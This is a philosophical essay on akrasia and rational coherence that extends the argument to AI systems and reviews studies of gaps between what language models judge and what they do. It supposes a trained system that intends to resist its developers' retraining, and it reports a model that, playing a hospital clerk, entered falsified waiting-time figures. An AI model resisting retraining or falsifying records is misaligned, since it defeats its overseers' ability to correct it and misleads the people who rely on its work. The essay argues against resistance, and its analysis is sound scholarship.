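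Kiesewetter's reply also requires that whenever someone's evidence supports the belief that she ought to resign, it also supports resigning. Advice is again the hard case. Suppose a retired auditor whom Ada has good reason to trust tells her, wrongly, that accountants who make errors like hers ought to resign. His word seems to be good evidence that she ought to. If it isn't also a reason to resign, her belief may be well supported while her reasons still favour staying. If she stayed, she would then be akratic without failing to respond to any of her reasons. Kiesewetter has to say either that the auditor's word gives her a reason to resign, or that it isn't good enough evidence to support her belief.

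Broome objects to any view on which rationality consists in responding correctly to reasons. On his account rationality depends only on the mind, whereas reasons can also depend on the facts around a person. If one accountant reads a real message from her trustees and another reads a perfect forgery, their minds seem alike but their reasons may differ. Kiesewetter's answer relies on Timothy Williamson's view that a person's evidence is what she knows, and that knowledge is a state of mind. The first accountant knows what her trustees think and the second doesn't, so on this view their minds differ too. Broome finds this answer unappealing because it expands the mind to include whatever facts are reasons. Most people would say that the two accountants have the same thing in mind and one of them has been unlucky.

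Another of Broome's objections concerns moral reasons. Doing the right thing because it is right shows that someone is moral, but it isn't clear that it also shows she is rational. Suppose Ada has stolen the money, knows she ought to resign, and doesn't intend to. Kiesewetter says that her fault is failing to respond to decisive reasons. But those reasons are moral ones, and a shameless thief who felt no obligation to resign would fail to respond to them too. Ada seems irrational in a way that the shameless thief isn't. Kiesewetter could reply that the shameless thief has a different fault, since her evidence supports believing that she ought to resign and she doesn't believe it. He would still have to explain why only Ada's fault strikes us as inner conflict.

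### A machine in the next building

Michael Bratman thinks that we usually, but not always, have a reason to be coherent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that we have a reason to be means-end coherent only because we have a reason to govern ourselves. Someone who can no longer revise an end can't govern herself with respect to that end. She therefore has no reason to be coherent about it, so coherence gives her no reason to take the means.

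In the numerical example, by contrast, Ada no longer ought to be coherent once her belief was fixed, because the akratic state was the better of the two that remained. For Bratman, the reason for coherence is already gone, so we don't have to compare the remaining states.

Bratman recognises a drawback here. The politician who can't give up his intention to stay in power, or his belief that he must intend to kill his rival to do so, is still irrational if he doesn't intend the murder, yet on Bratman's view he has no reason to be coherent. So for people whose ends are fixed, Bratman has to accept that rationality can require something they have no reason to do, a possibility Broome leaves open for everyone.

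John Brunero raised a further difficulty. Suppose a woman can't revise her end but doesn't know this. She thinks carefully about what to do and decides to intend the means. She seems to be governing herself. If so, on Bratman's view she has a reason to be coherent. Since she can be coherent only by intending the means, she also has a reason to intend them, however bad the end may be.

The case of the intervener who guards Ada's belief is a similar one about akrasia. He sits in the next building, ready to switch on his machine if she is about to change her mind. Ada knows nothing about him. She spends the evening going over the budget error, concludes again that she ought to resign, and writes her letter, all while the machine stays off. She does all of this on her own, so it is hard to deny that she governs herself.

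Bratman might reply that a person who can't change her mind isn't governing herself, whether or not she knows it. Ada would then govern herself only on evenings when the machine is unplugged, even though her thinking is the same when it is plugged in. Frankfurt designed his examples to show that people can be responsible for what they do even when somebody would have stopped them from doing anything else. If we accept this about responsibility, it is natural to accept it about self-government too.

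It might be better to accept that Ada still has a reason to be coherent, but not a conclusive one. She would then have a reason to intend to resign, but the charity's need for her and her father's income could easily outweigh it. Many people will find even this weak reason implausible, though it is much easier to accept than the conclusion that she ought to intend to resign.

Bratman's reply is also harder to defend for beliefs about what one ought to do than for ends. Someone who can't abandon an end, like the smoker who can't give up smoking, can seem to have lost control. But people often can't give up a belief because all their evidence supports it, and this doesn't threaten their self-government. Broome's driver, who has misleading evidence that she ought to turn right, can't change her mind before the junction. Even if she knows this, she is no less in control of where she is going.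 If self-government gives her a reason to be coherent, she still has that reason, and she can comply with it only by intending to turn right.

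## Whether the argument applies to systems whose goals come from training

Broome's driver cannot change her mind before the junction because all her evidence points the same way. An AI system might be unable to change its mind because of how its developers trained it. Developers repeatedly adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, to improve the system's output. The system's dispositions come from this process, and developers don't write its judgements and goals by hand. If some of these dispositions amount to beliefs and intentions, the argument from a fixed belief may apply to the system as well as to Ada. Philosophers developed the argument about people, so applying it to AI extends their work and is not a position they defend.

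Suppose Ada's charity gives its routine bookkeeping to a learned system, which reads the bank statements and writes and sends letters. The system finds four pounds missing. Because of its training, it judges that it ought to report every discrepancy to the regulator immediately. It ought to ask the trustees first, because a report would freeze the charity's account and the staff would go unpaid. The system is drafting a letter to the trustees and doesn't plan to report anything, despite its judgement. If that judgement is a belief and its plan is an intention, it is akratic in the same way as Ada.

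### Two outputs or two attitudes

Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, discusses a similar conflict between two beliefs. An agent is epistemically akratic if it believes something while believing that its evidence doesn't justify this belief. In Agolli's main example, an AI agent soundly concludes from a software library's code that attackers could exploit one of its functions. A reliable evaluator then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The warning is wrong this time and doesn't identify any error. The part of the agent that assesses the agent's conclusions accepts the warning, but the agent still believes that attackers could exploit the function.

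A language model can easily produce something that looks like akrasia. It may write in response to one prompt that attackers can exploit a function, and in response to another that its analysis doesn't justify saying so. Agolli thinks these responses alone aren't enough to attribute akrasia to it. To count as a belief, the conclusion has to serve as an unconditional premise in the agent's further reasoning and guide what it does. An agent reasons from a working hypothesis only conditionally, to decide what to check next. The judgement that the analysis doesn't justify the conclusion also needs a continuing role, such as making the agent qualify its report or ask for verification.

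Agolli suggests an experiment to distinguish two attitudes from one attitude that an agent expresses inconsistently. Suppose an internal signal, such as the agent's confidence, determines whether it keeps a conclusion under challenge. Researchers could change the signal without changing the evaluator's warning or record. If the agent has two attitudes, changing the signal should affect whether it keeps the conclusion but not whether it judges the conclusion justified. Researchers could then keep the signal strong and change the evaluator's record, which should affect the judgement but not whether the agent keeps the conclusion. Neuropsychologists have long used this pattern, called a double dissociation, as evidence that two capacities rest on separate mechanisms.

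We could test the bookkeeping system in much the same way. Suppose rewording the regulator's guidance changes the system's verdict about what it ought to do but not its plan, while increasing the wages due this month changes its plan but not its verdict. The verdict and the plan would then respond to different considerations, which is what Coates thinks is wrong with Ada.

Asking the system what it thinks would be less reliable. Agolli cites a study by Orgad and colleagues in which a classifier that read a model's internal states detected the model's errors better than the model did when asked whether its answer was true (0.85 versus 0.74, where 0.5 is chance). So a model can contain information about its mistakes that its reports don't reflect. Agolli adds that nobody has yet shown that a current system has the kind of split the example describes.

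### Tests for belief

Even if the verdict and the plan are separate states, the verdict may not be a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose criteria for treating something inside a large language model as a belief. Researchers can't discover a model's opinions by offering it bets, since it has no use for the winnings, but they can inspect and alter its internal states directly. One common tool is a probe, a separate program that tries to work out from those states whether the model represents a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein ask four things of a representation that a probe finds:

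- **Accuracy:** it should be mostly right about matters on which we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it should be roughly consistent, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change it.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it should work for different subjects.
- **Use:** the model should tend to use it, in a role appropriate to belief, in producing its output.

A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and no single criterion is enough. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that other researchers had trained for accuracy alone. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence alone is also not enough, because properties other than truth, such as being what most Westerners believe, can satisfy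 it.

These problems are worse for judgements about what one ought to do. Researchers can check accuracy only against settled facts, and Herrmann and Levinstein exclude contested claims such as "humans have free will". Whether the system ought to report four missing pounds may be contested too. We would have to find its representation of truth by asking about capitals and penguins, and hope that it uses the same representation for duties. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against this, in cases where a model seemed to represent truth differently even for positive and negative statements about cities. A probe might also detect only what most people would say the system ought to do. Hare similarly thought that some people who seem akratic were merely repeating other people's opinions.

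The criterion of use raises a difficulty specific to akrasia. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers alter its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it registers as false, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, this is evidence that it was using the representation. But if they altered the bookkeeping system's verdict that it ought to report, its plan might not change, because the plan already goes against the verdict. However, the criterion requires only that the model *tend* to use its representations, so the system can still count as believing that it ought to report if it usually plans in line with its verdicts and relies on this one when it advises other charities. If its verdicts never affected its plans, it would be more natural to say that it merely produces sentences about duties.

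The system also needs an intention. Herrmann and Levinstein say it isn't clear that language models have preferences, but they had in mind models that only produce text, whose behaviour gives us little evidence either way. The bookkeeping system's behaviour gives us more. If the system keeps to its plan to consult the trustees, rules out steps that conflict with the plan, and returns to the plan after an interruption, it does much of what Bratman thinks a person with an intention does.

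### Who has to be consistent

We also need to know which attitudes belong together. Millgram (2026), in *A Life Hack with a Future*, points out that if I believe both a claim and its negation, I am inconsistent, but if I believe the claim and you believe its negation, we merely disagree. He argues that one of the main functions of a self is to mark the boundary within which we demand consistency. The demand is useful because it makes people look for their mistakes. We can't extend it to all the information that everyone has, because the computation would be impossible, but we do make similar demands of corporations as well as human beings.

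The boundary of a single agent is less obvious for a learned system, because many copies with the same weights may be working at once. Suppose one copy judges that it ought to report the discrepancy, while another, with no access to the first, plans to write only to the trustees. This looks more like a disagreement between two clerks than like akrasia. The demand for consistency makes more sense if a single copy makes both the judgment and the plan during one task, because the system can then use the conflict to find its mistake.

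Millgram doesn't settle whether we should treat AI agents as selves. He thinks it is too early to know whether they will need the techniques people use to manage consistency. He mentions Richard Sutton's view that progress in AI comes from increasing computing power, not from copying how people solve problems. Human brains don't gain capacity this way, so people will still need these techniques even if AI systems don't. If consistency matters mainly because of human limitations, the first step of the argument, that the agent ought to be coherent, would need a different defence for a system without those limitations.

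### What stays fixed when the weights do

A model's weights don't normally change while people are using it, and Herrmann and Levinstein note that a standard language model has no memory of one session when it starts the next. Its judgements can still change within a session, because they depend both on the weights and on its context, the text it has to work with in that session. A model can learn from its context, and if it has beliefs, it may revise them until the session ends.

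So the bookkeeping system's belief can change even when its weights are frozen. If the trustees paste in a rule that charities needn't report sums under a hundred pounds, the system may drop the belief. If it can look up the rule itself, it has its own way to lose the belief, just as Ada does when she can reread the trustees' message.

The belief is fixed only if it would survive every change of context that the system can bring about before it has to act. Some judgements may nearly meet this condition. Agolli describes experiments by Kumaran and colleagues in which a model was very sensitive to contrary advice when its confidence in an answer was below a certain level, but abruptly became resistant above that level. In other experiments, models gave up correct answers merely because a user challenged them. These results don't concern judgements about what to do, but they suggest that a single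 model may hold some judgements much too loosely and others much too firmly.

Retraining could remove a judgement that survives every context, but the developers do the retraining, so it isn't a means open to the system. Their role is the opposite of the role of the intervener in the next building, who would stop Ada from losing a belief she could otherwise lose. It may well be that the developers ought to retrain the system. The system could perhaps write and ask them to, as someone with an obsession might ask a doctor for help, but it might have to deal with the missing four pounds before they replied.

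On Helton's revisability view, the judgement isn't a belief if no possible context could change it. The critic therefore needs a case in which the system would revise its judgement if it had the right information, but can't get that information. Such a case is plausible, since the rule about small sums might be in a folder that the system has no permission to open, and the trustees might be away until Monday.

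### The argument applied to the bookkeeping system

Suppose the system is in that position. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The system ought to make it true that, if it believes it ought to report the discrepancy, it intends to report it.
2. It cannot lose the belief by anything it is able to do before it must act.
3. So intending to report is the only way it can make the conditional true, and it is enough to make it true.
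4. If an agent ought to do something, and some means to it is both necessary and sufficient, the agent ought to take that means.
5. So the system ought to intend to report the discrepancy.

The conclusion is false, because reporting would freeze the account and leave the staff unpaid. The first step fails if a machine isn't the sort of thing that ought to do anything, but then we would also have to withdraw the claim that the system ought to ask the trustees.

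It is easier to deny only that the system ought always to be coherent. The proposed reasons for coherence look even weaker here than they did for Ada. The system won't sleep better if it resolves the conflict, and Bratman's appeal to self-government applies only if the system governs itself. Its developers may want it to be coherent because coherent systems are easier to predict. That gives them a reason to build it that way, but it doesn't follow that the system has a reason to be coherent when that would mean writing to the regulator.

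Even the developers' reason has limits. Agolli considers a veto that would withdraw any conclusion the agent's self-assessment rejects. Suppose an evaluator has warned against 1,000 of the agent's conclusions, 900 reached by defective reasoning and 100 by sound reasoning. Keeping a sound conclusion earns a point, keeping a defective one loses one, and giving up a conclusion scores nothing. The agent has an internal signal that is present for 95 of the sound conclusions and 45 of the defective ones, but its self-assessment can't use this signal and relies on a different clue.

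| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Defective conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep those with the signal | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| Keep those with the signal, subject to the veto | 38 | 1 | 37 |

Giving the self-assessment a veto would matter only where the agent would keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. There are 101 such conclusions, and the self-assessment is wrong about 57 of them, although it is right about 920 of the full thousand. It does badly on the 101 because the agent keeps only conclusions that have the signal, and the signal usually accompanies sound reasoning. Agolli doesn't recommend ignoring the self-assessment, since 44 of the 101 are defective. The agent can keep all 101 for now and check them before reporting them.

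Agolli chose these numbers to show what is possible, not to describe an existing system, but they illustrate why a designer might prefer a system with a conflict to one without. The bookkeeping system's plan may respond to the unpaid wages while its verdict doesn't. Forcing the plan to agree with the verdict would then remove the conflict by making the system do the wrong thing. Rewarding agreement during training wouldn't reliably help either, because training could change whichever of the two is right. The wide-scope requirement also doesn't specify which attitude to change, as Agolli notes in the case of belief.

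Way's reply applies almost unchanged to these systems. If the system ought to report, it ought to intend to report. This would be true of any agent that has intentions, and it may give the system an object-given reason not to combine its verdict with its plan. But such reasons don't pass from one attitude to another just because the system can't comply otherwise. A reward in training can change a system's weights without being a consideration the system takes into account. The reward would then explain why the system has an attitude without giving it a state-given reason to have that attitude, unlike the billionaire's prize for intending to drink the toxin.

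Kiesewetter's reply is harder to apply here because it depends on what the system's evidence is. Herrmann and Levinstein say that we control a model's evidence through its training data and prompts, and could in principle trick it into terrible beliefs. Suppose the training data consistently but wrongly stated that charities must report every discrepancy. The system's verdict might then be well supported, and Kiesewetter could say that the system ought to intend to report because of this evidence. If the system acquired the same verdict only because trainers rewarded strict-sounding answers, it would be unsupported, and the system ought to go on writing to the trustees. As with Ada, whether the verdict is fixed makes no difference.

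It isn't clear, though, that training data remain part of a system's evidence after training. The system can't consult them again, and they may have left only a tendency to give certain answers. Agolli raises a similar question about the internal signal and says that reliability acquired through training wouldn't by itself make the signal part of the agent's evidence. People also forget where they learned things, but Kiesewetter can say that they still know what they learned. A system can't know a false statement from its training data, so he would need to explain what evidence the system still has in that case.

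### Goals without verdicts

So far the system has had a verdict about what it ought to do, but a system could also have a goal without one. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) takes a system's goal to be whatever it acts towards. He is replying to Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who argue that a superintelligent system would be able to reason about ethics and so would revise a destructive goal. One of their examples is a system whose only goal is to win at Go. Häggström grants that such a system might work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, but he thinks this would make no difference to its plans, because it isn't trying to keep the Ten Commandments.

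He thinks knowledge of morality would be sure to stop such a system only if three contested claims were true: there is an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and knowing it compels such an agent to act on it. The last claim is a form of moral internalism, and it rules out akrasia about morality in sufficiently intelligent agents. The enkratic requirement is much weaker. It implies that a system would be *irrational* if it believed it ought to spare people and didn't intend to, but not that this couldn't happen. If the Go-playing system has no beliefs about what it ought to do, the requirement doesn't apply to it, though means-end coherence still does.

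Häggström's definition of a goal also implies that a system can't adopt a new goal and fail to act on it. This is reasonable for goals, but if we defined judgements about what one ought to do in the same way, we would make akrasia impossible, as Hare did. So we shouldn't infer from a system's trained goal that it judges the goal worth pursuing, or infer from such a judgement that it has the goal.

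### Whether an agent must keep its goals

A trained goal might be hard to remove because the system acts to keep it. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as surviving, acquiring resources, and preserving their final goals. Häggström explains goal preservation with a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is its present goal. It therefore compares how many paperclips each choice would lead to, and it will usually find that it should keep the goal it has.

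In one exception, a more powerful system might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the first system changes its goal, and promise a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The first system would then change its goal for the sake of paperclips. When someone asked Häggström why a very intelligent system couldn't recognize that ecosystems matter more, he answered that if a system switched goals for this reason, its goal had never been to maximize paperclips, but to make them until it found something worthier to do. He admits this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

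Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to test the thesis and finds some support for it. Even if we choose an agent's basic desires at random, instrumental rationality biases it towards choices that preserve those desires. The claim describes a general tendency and allows for exceptions like the paperclip ultimatum.

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish choosing suitable means to one's ends from choosing the ends themselves for good reasons, and point out that the instrumental convergence thesis relies only on the first. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has.

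Suppose Marian has the goal of painting a wall blue, which will take her two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She spends the first day painting and never presses the button. On the second day she does no painting, but she no longer has the goal, so she isn't neglecting the means to it.

Critics object that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still has her goal at that point and knows that the wall won't be blue unless she keeps it. Southan, Ward and Semler agree that it is normally irrational to ensure that one will later lack the means to one's goal. But they make an exception when the means is continuing to have the goal, since by the time Marian fails to paint the wall, painting it is no longer her goal. The critics reply that means-end irrationality is failing to take the means one's goal requires,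 whether or not the goal is achieved. Marian could therefore be irrational on Monday even if a neighbour painted the wall for her on Tuesday.

The critics seem to be right about Marian. Before she loses the goal, she can intend to paint the wall, believe that she will paint it only if she now intends to press the button, and still not intend to press it. She is then means-end incoherent by the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But if means-end coherence has wide scope, it doesn't require her to protect the goal, because she could also become coherent by giving it up immediately. So Southan, Ward and Semler can still be right that an agent that abandons its goal isn't irrational. Their argument is less convincing for an agent that still has a goal and knowingly allows itself to lose it later.

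Another objection is that the timing problem arises only for agents that ignore the future or judge it in an odd way. Suppose a system makes ten paperclips today whatever it does. Tomorrow it will make ten more if it keeps its goal, but if it changes its goal to baking cakes, it will bake fifty cakes and make no paperclips. If we judge both days by today's goal, keeping it scores 20 and changing it scores 10. If we judge each day by the goal the system has on that day, keeping it still scores 20, but changing it scores 60. An agent that used the second method would want to switch to whatever goal was easiest to achieve, and we don't usually think of someone with a goal that way.

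The defence is that the timing problem doesn't depend on either calculation. The claim is that changing goals wouldn't leave the agent failing at any goal it has, not that it would satisfy the agent more. This is true of the goals it will have tomorrow. But if its goal today is that there be as many paperclips as possible, tomorrow included, the second calculation leaves out part of that goal. Whether instrumental rationality favours keeping a goal therefore depends partly on what it is to have one. An agent that intended to make paperclips only as long as that was its goal would have no reason to prevent a change.

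Critics also doubt that such a conditional attitude counts as a goal. Gandhi wouldn't take a pill that would make him want to murder people, even though he would have no objection to murder after taking it. He wants people not to be killed, whatever he may want later. Someone who accepts the timing problem can reply that Gandhi believes murder is wrong, and that this belief gives him a reason to refuse the pill that is independent of instrumental rationality. If he concludes that he ought to refuse but doesn't intend to, he violates the enkratic requirement. This reply explains Gandhi's case well, but it doesn't cover an egoist who refuses a pill that would make her generous, because she needn't believe she ought to remain selfish.

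### A goal the system cannot drop

The wide-scope account of Marian assumes that she can give up her goal on the first day, but a trained system may be unable to give up its goal. Suppose training has given the bookkeeping system a lasting goal of reporting every discrepancy, and nothing it can do today will remove this goal. It learns that its developers will retrain it tomorrow, and it correctly believes that it will achieve its goal only if it intends to prevent this. We can then extend Setiya's argument about the smoker to the system. If the system ought to be means-end coherent, and can be coherent only by intending to prevent the retraining, then it ought to intend to prevent the retraining.

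This conclusion is even less plausible than the one about the four pounds. The system has a bad goal and the developers are about to correct it, so it ought not to stop them. The replies to Setiya's argument also apply here. Way can deny that the system's reason to be coherent passes to the intention to stop the developers, and Broome can leave open whether the system ought to be coherent at all. Neither has to accept that the system ought to resist retraining merely because it can't drop its goal.

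It doesn't follow that the system *won't* resist. An agent can do what it ought not to do, and it can fail to do what rationality requires, as Ada does. Southan, Ward and Semler argue only that abandoning a goal isn't instrumentally irrational, which could be true even if every actual system kept its goals. Some critics expect developers to build systems that judge the future by their present goals, because people judge it that way and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. These critics may be right even if instrumental rationality doesn't require any agent to keep its goals, since training could still produce this tendency.

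We may be able to infer a little about behaviour from norms of rationality if, as some philosophers suggest, having intentions partly consists in tending towards instrumental rationality. We should then expect any system with intentions to take the means to its ends fairly often. But a tendency allows for exceptions, and the bookkeeping system's letter to the trustees might be a rare lapse or one of many. To find out, we would have to compare what the system judges it ought to do with what it does over a large number of cases.

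## Whether language models act on what they judge they ought to do

Several research groups have compared what language models say is right or best with what the same models choose. A mismatch is often called a knowing-doing gap, but only some gaps would be akrasia. Suppose the bookkeeping system writes that it ought to report the four missing pounds and then doesn't report them. If it believes what it wrote and doesn't intend to report them, it is akratic. But it may intend to report them and fill in the wrong form, which is a failure of skill. It may have reached different verdicts in response to different prompts, so that it never had the belief and lacked the intention at the same time. Or the sentence it wrote may express no belief, because that sentence influences nothing else the system does.

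### The best button and the button pressed

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's open Gemma2 models on a simple game. The model sees a set of coloured buttons. Each pays a random reward around a fixed average that the model doesn't know, and the model has 50 presses to collect as much as it can. It has to balance pressing the button that has paid best so far against trying others that might pay better. A standard rule for doing this, the upper-confidence-bound rule, gives each button a value:

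value = average reward so far + bonus for uncertainty

The bonus shrinks as the player presses the button more often. An unpressed button has infinite value, so a player following the rule tries every button before repeating any.

The researchers asked the largest model, Gemma2 27B, to write out the rule, calculate the values, and choose accordingly. They counted a calculation as correct if it gave the highest value to the right button, and 87% were correct. They called a choice optimal if the chosen button had the highest value of all, and greedy if it had the highest value only among the buttons already tried, so every greedy choice passed over an untried button with a higher value. Even when the calculation was correct, they report that 58% of choices were greedy and only 21% were optimal. (Elsewhere the paper gives 89% for correct calculations and 64% for greedy choices.)

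Schmied and colleagues conclude that the model knows how to solve the task but fails to act on its knowledge. The one response they print suggests instead that the model drew the wrong conclusion from its own figures and then acted on it. The model had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It gave blue a value of 1.17, green 1.47, and the other buttons infinity. It then wrote that green had the highest value, and pressed green. A person who made the same mistake wouldn't be akratic, because she would be acting on her conclusion.

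One response doesn't show what happened in the others. The scoring can't separate akrasia from a bad inference either, because it compares the model's choices with calculated values, not with what the model concluded it should press. Other results also suggest a lack of skill. When the researchers made the models try every button at the start, Gemma2 27B came close to matching the rule.

They also trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning, rewarding reasoning that led to good results in the game. Both models then lost less reward relative to the best possible play, and the share of buttons that the 2B model tried rose by 12%. Adding a reward for trying new buttons raised that share from 50% to 70%. Schmied and colleagues say that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but these figures measure how well the models play, not how often they press the right button after calculating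 correctly.

### Blocked moves in a grid

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, examined the internal workings of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it chose moves on a nine-by-nine grid. Working from a text map, the model had to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. They analysed 3,194 moves from 200 runs, all on one layout.

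They used probes to estimate where the model took itself to be, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. They then inferred from the model's own moves how much it valued being in each state. The belief-action gap is the value it gave up by making the move it made:

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the actual move

Both expectations use the estimated beliefs. In a constructed example from Okcu and colleagues, moving up is worth 3.95 and moving right is worth 2.47, so a model that moves right has a gap of 1.48.

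The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. For states the probes had not seen in training, they identified the exact location 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards, so the gap's narrowing was not due to a more precise representation of the model's position.

We can learn little about akrasia from these gaps, because nobody asked the model what it ought to do. The inferred values also predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, with four moves to choose from. A large gap may therefore mean that the researchers misidentified what the model valued. Inferring verdicts from behaviour would also hide akrasia. We would see that Ada booked the auditors and conclude that she thinks she ought to stay.

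Three moves look more like real conflicts. In each, the model tried to walk into a wall, although when asked separately it correctly said that the way was blocked. If it was trying to reach the goal, it failed to take the means. But the researchers point out that a separate question may bring out information that the model didn't use when it moved. These may therefore be mistakes, like walking into a glass door that you could have said was shut if asked.

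Okcu and colleagues also tested what drives the model's choice. They stopped its reasoning partway, added a sentence saying that the correct move was the one it currently ranked second, and made it choose. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, it switched to the suggested move every time. When that probability was at least 0.95, the model still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases.

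Reasoning taken from a different decision had a similar effect. When the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another, the model gave a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67 to the move that reasoning had originally led to, and about 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that belonged with the prompt. Editing the model's internal activations was much less effective. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than pushing them in a random direction. Replacing all the activations over the last twelve tokens (small pieces of text) produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases. The researchers allow that other edits might work better.

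The added sentence is the part of this experiment closest to the enkratic requirement, since a claim that a move is correct resembles a judgment about what to do. The model usually made the move. This fits the printed response from Gemma2, which pressed the button it had just called best. When gpt-oss-20b didn't act on the sentence, it wasn't necessarily akratic, because the researchers wrote the sentence and the model may not have accepted it.

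### Ten values and one piece of advice

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) collected 4,941 dilemmas in which a user wants advice. For each dilemma, they first asked language models whether each of ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, achievement and benevolence, should be encouraged, discouraged or treated neutrally in advising the user. In separate prompts, they then asked the models to write the advice, either immediately or after four steps of reasoning.

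Two other language models then labelled which values the advice promoted or opposed. On a sample of 240 examples, their labels agreed fairly well with those of human annotators (0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The researchers ran GPT-4o on the full set and compared it with three other models on about 500 dilemmas. The scores below measure how well the advice matched the stated values, where 1 is a perfect match.

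| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Reasoning made the advice match the model's stated values less closely in three of the four models. The researchers call this pseudo-deliberation, because the reasoning looks principled but doesn't make the advice fit those values.

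The model was asked what it *should* do when advising, but it gave ten answers about ten separate values, and none of them was a judgement about what advice it should give all things considered. They are more like Jimmy's judgement that the Wheaties are healthier than the mousse, so advice that conflicts with one of them is not necessarily akratic. The scoring also treats advice that leaves out a value as if it were neutral about that value. If a model answers that seven values should be encouraged and then gives sensible advice that touches on two, it loses marks for the other five.

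GPT-4o often considered achievement, power or stimulation in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice. Someone who considers a friend's career but advises the friend to put health first does the same, without acting against their own judgement. A change of judgement between prompts could explain some of the remaining mismatch. The enkratic requirement concerns verdicts about what one ought to do, and the model's stated values aren't verdicts of that kind. They still seem meaningful, since the advice matches them better than chance, and a smaller version of GPT-4o gave consistent answers to differently worded questions about 92% of the time.

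Rakshit and colleagues also built a system of several agents that compares GPT-4o's output with its stated values and rewrites it. Rewriting the finished advice raised the score from 0.451 to 0.577, whereas revising only the reasoning raised it from 0.432 to 0.444. Human judges also preferred the rewritten advice, but the researchers had asked them which version better matched the stated values, not which was better advice. Rewriting also doesn't make a model act *on* its values, and the model is still rather like Ryan, who dieted to please his boss.

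### Dana's waiting times

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) contains the closest test of akrasia. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital's administration office. The average emergency room wait was 38 minutes. If it were below 30, the hospital would receive a bonus that funds three jobs, including Dana's. She can enter the true figure, adjust some handwritten records and enter 29, or ask for an extension.

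In one prompt, the model reads about Dana, gives its reasons, and then says which option she should choose. In another, the model is told that it is Dana and replies with only the letter of its choice. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the research institute Ai2, consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure. As Dana, it entered the false figure in 20 of 32 attempts.

The full set has 248 scenarios with several kinds of pressure, such as a tempting shortcut or loyalty to a group. Each has a twin in which mundane details replace the pressure. Reblitz-Richardson first selected 136 scenarios in which OLMo-3's actions were mixed or went clearly against its judgement. In 19% of those that allowed a comparison, the model usually took the action it had judged wrong. The figure for the twins was 10%, so about half of the gap between judgement and action was there without any pressure.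 When a system prompt ordered the model to take the wrong action, the figure was 58%.

The difference between 19% and 10% is uncertain, because the most careful estimate of its range reaches zero. A second measure, based on the probability the model gave to the wrong option, is more precise. On this measure, pressure widened the gap between acting and judging by about 5 percentage points (95% interval, 2 to 9).

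OLMo-3's judgements were also unsteady, since rewording the story changed its preferred option in 30% of scenarios. Some apparent conflicts could therefore be changes of judgement between prompts. Reblitz-Richardson checked this by looking only at scenarios in which the model chose the same option under four wordings. The extra gap under pressure rose to about 8 points, whereas we would expect it to shrink if unsteady judgement were producing it.

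Even so, the gap may not be akrasia. The enkratic requirement covers only beliefs about what one ought to do oneself, and the model's verdict is about what Dana should do. The model is identified as Dana only in the prompt where it acts. That prompt also doesn't include the earlier verdict, so the two runs resemble two people who disagree. And the model reasons before judging but acts immediately, so it may act before forming any view about what to do.

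The best argument for calling it akrasia is that people keep their beliefs when they aren't thinking about them. Ada believes that she ought to resign even when she is asleep. If OLMo-3's weights reliably dispose it to condemn the false entry whenever someone asks, perhaps it still has that belief while it enters the false figure. This is a reasonable view of what a model's beliefs might be, but to apply it here we would need to know that the model condemns the entry while it is playing Dana. In the experiment, the model is asked for its verdict only about Dana as someone else.

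Pressure also affects what the model judges it ought to do. In the selected scenarios, pressure raised the average probability of the wrong option from 0.28 to 0.44 when the model acted, and from 0.16 to 0.26 when it judged. So a good part of the effect of pressure was to make the wrong option seem right, which is closer to rationalising than to akrasia.

### The same weights after different training

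Reblitz-Richardson then compared five models on 586 scenarios that were not selected by how any model behaved. This time the models gave only a letter both when judging and when acting, so they had no more time to think about one than the other. For each scenario, the extra gap under pressure is:

E = (A − J) − (A′ − J′)

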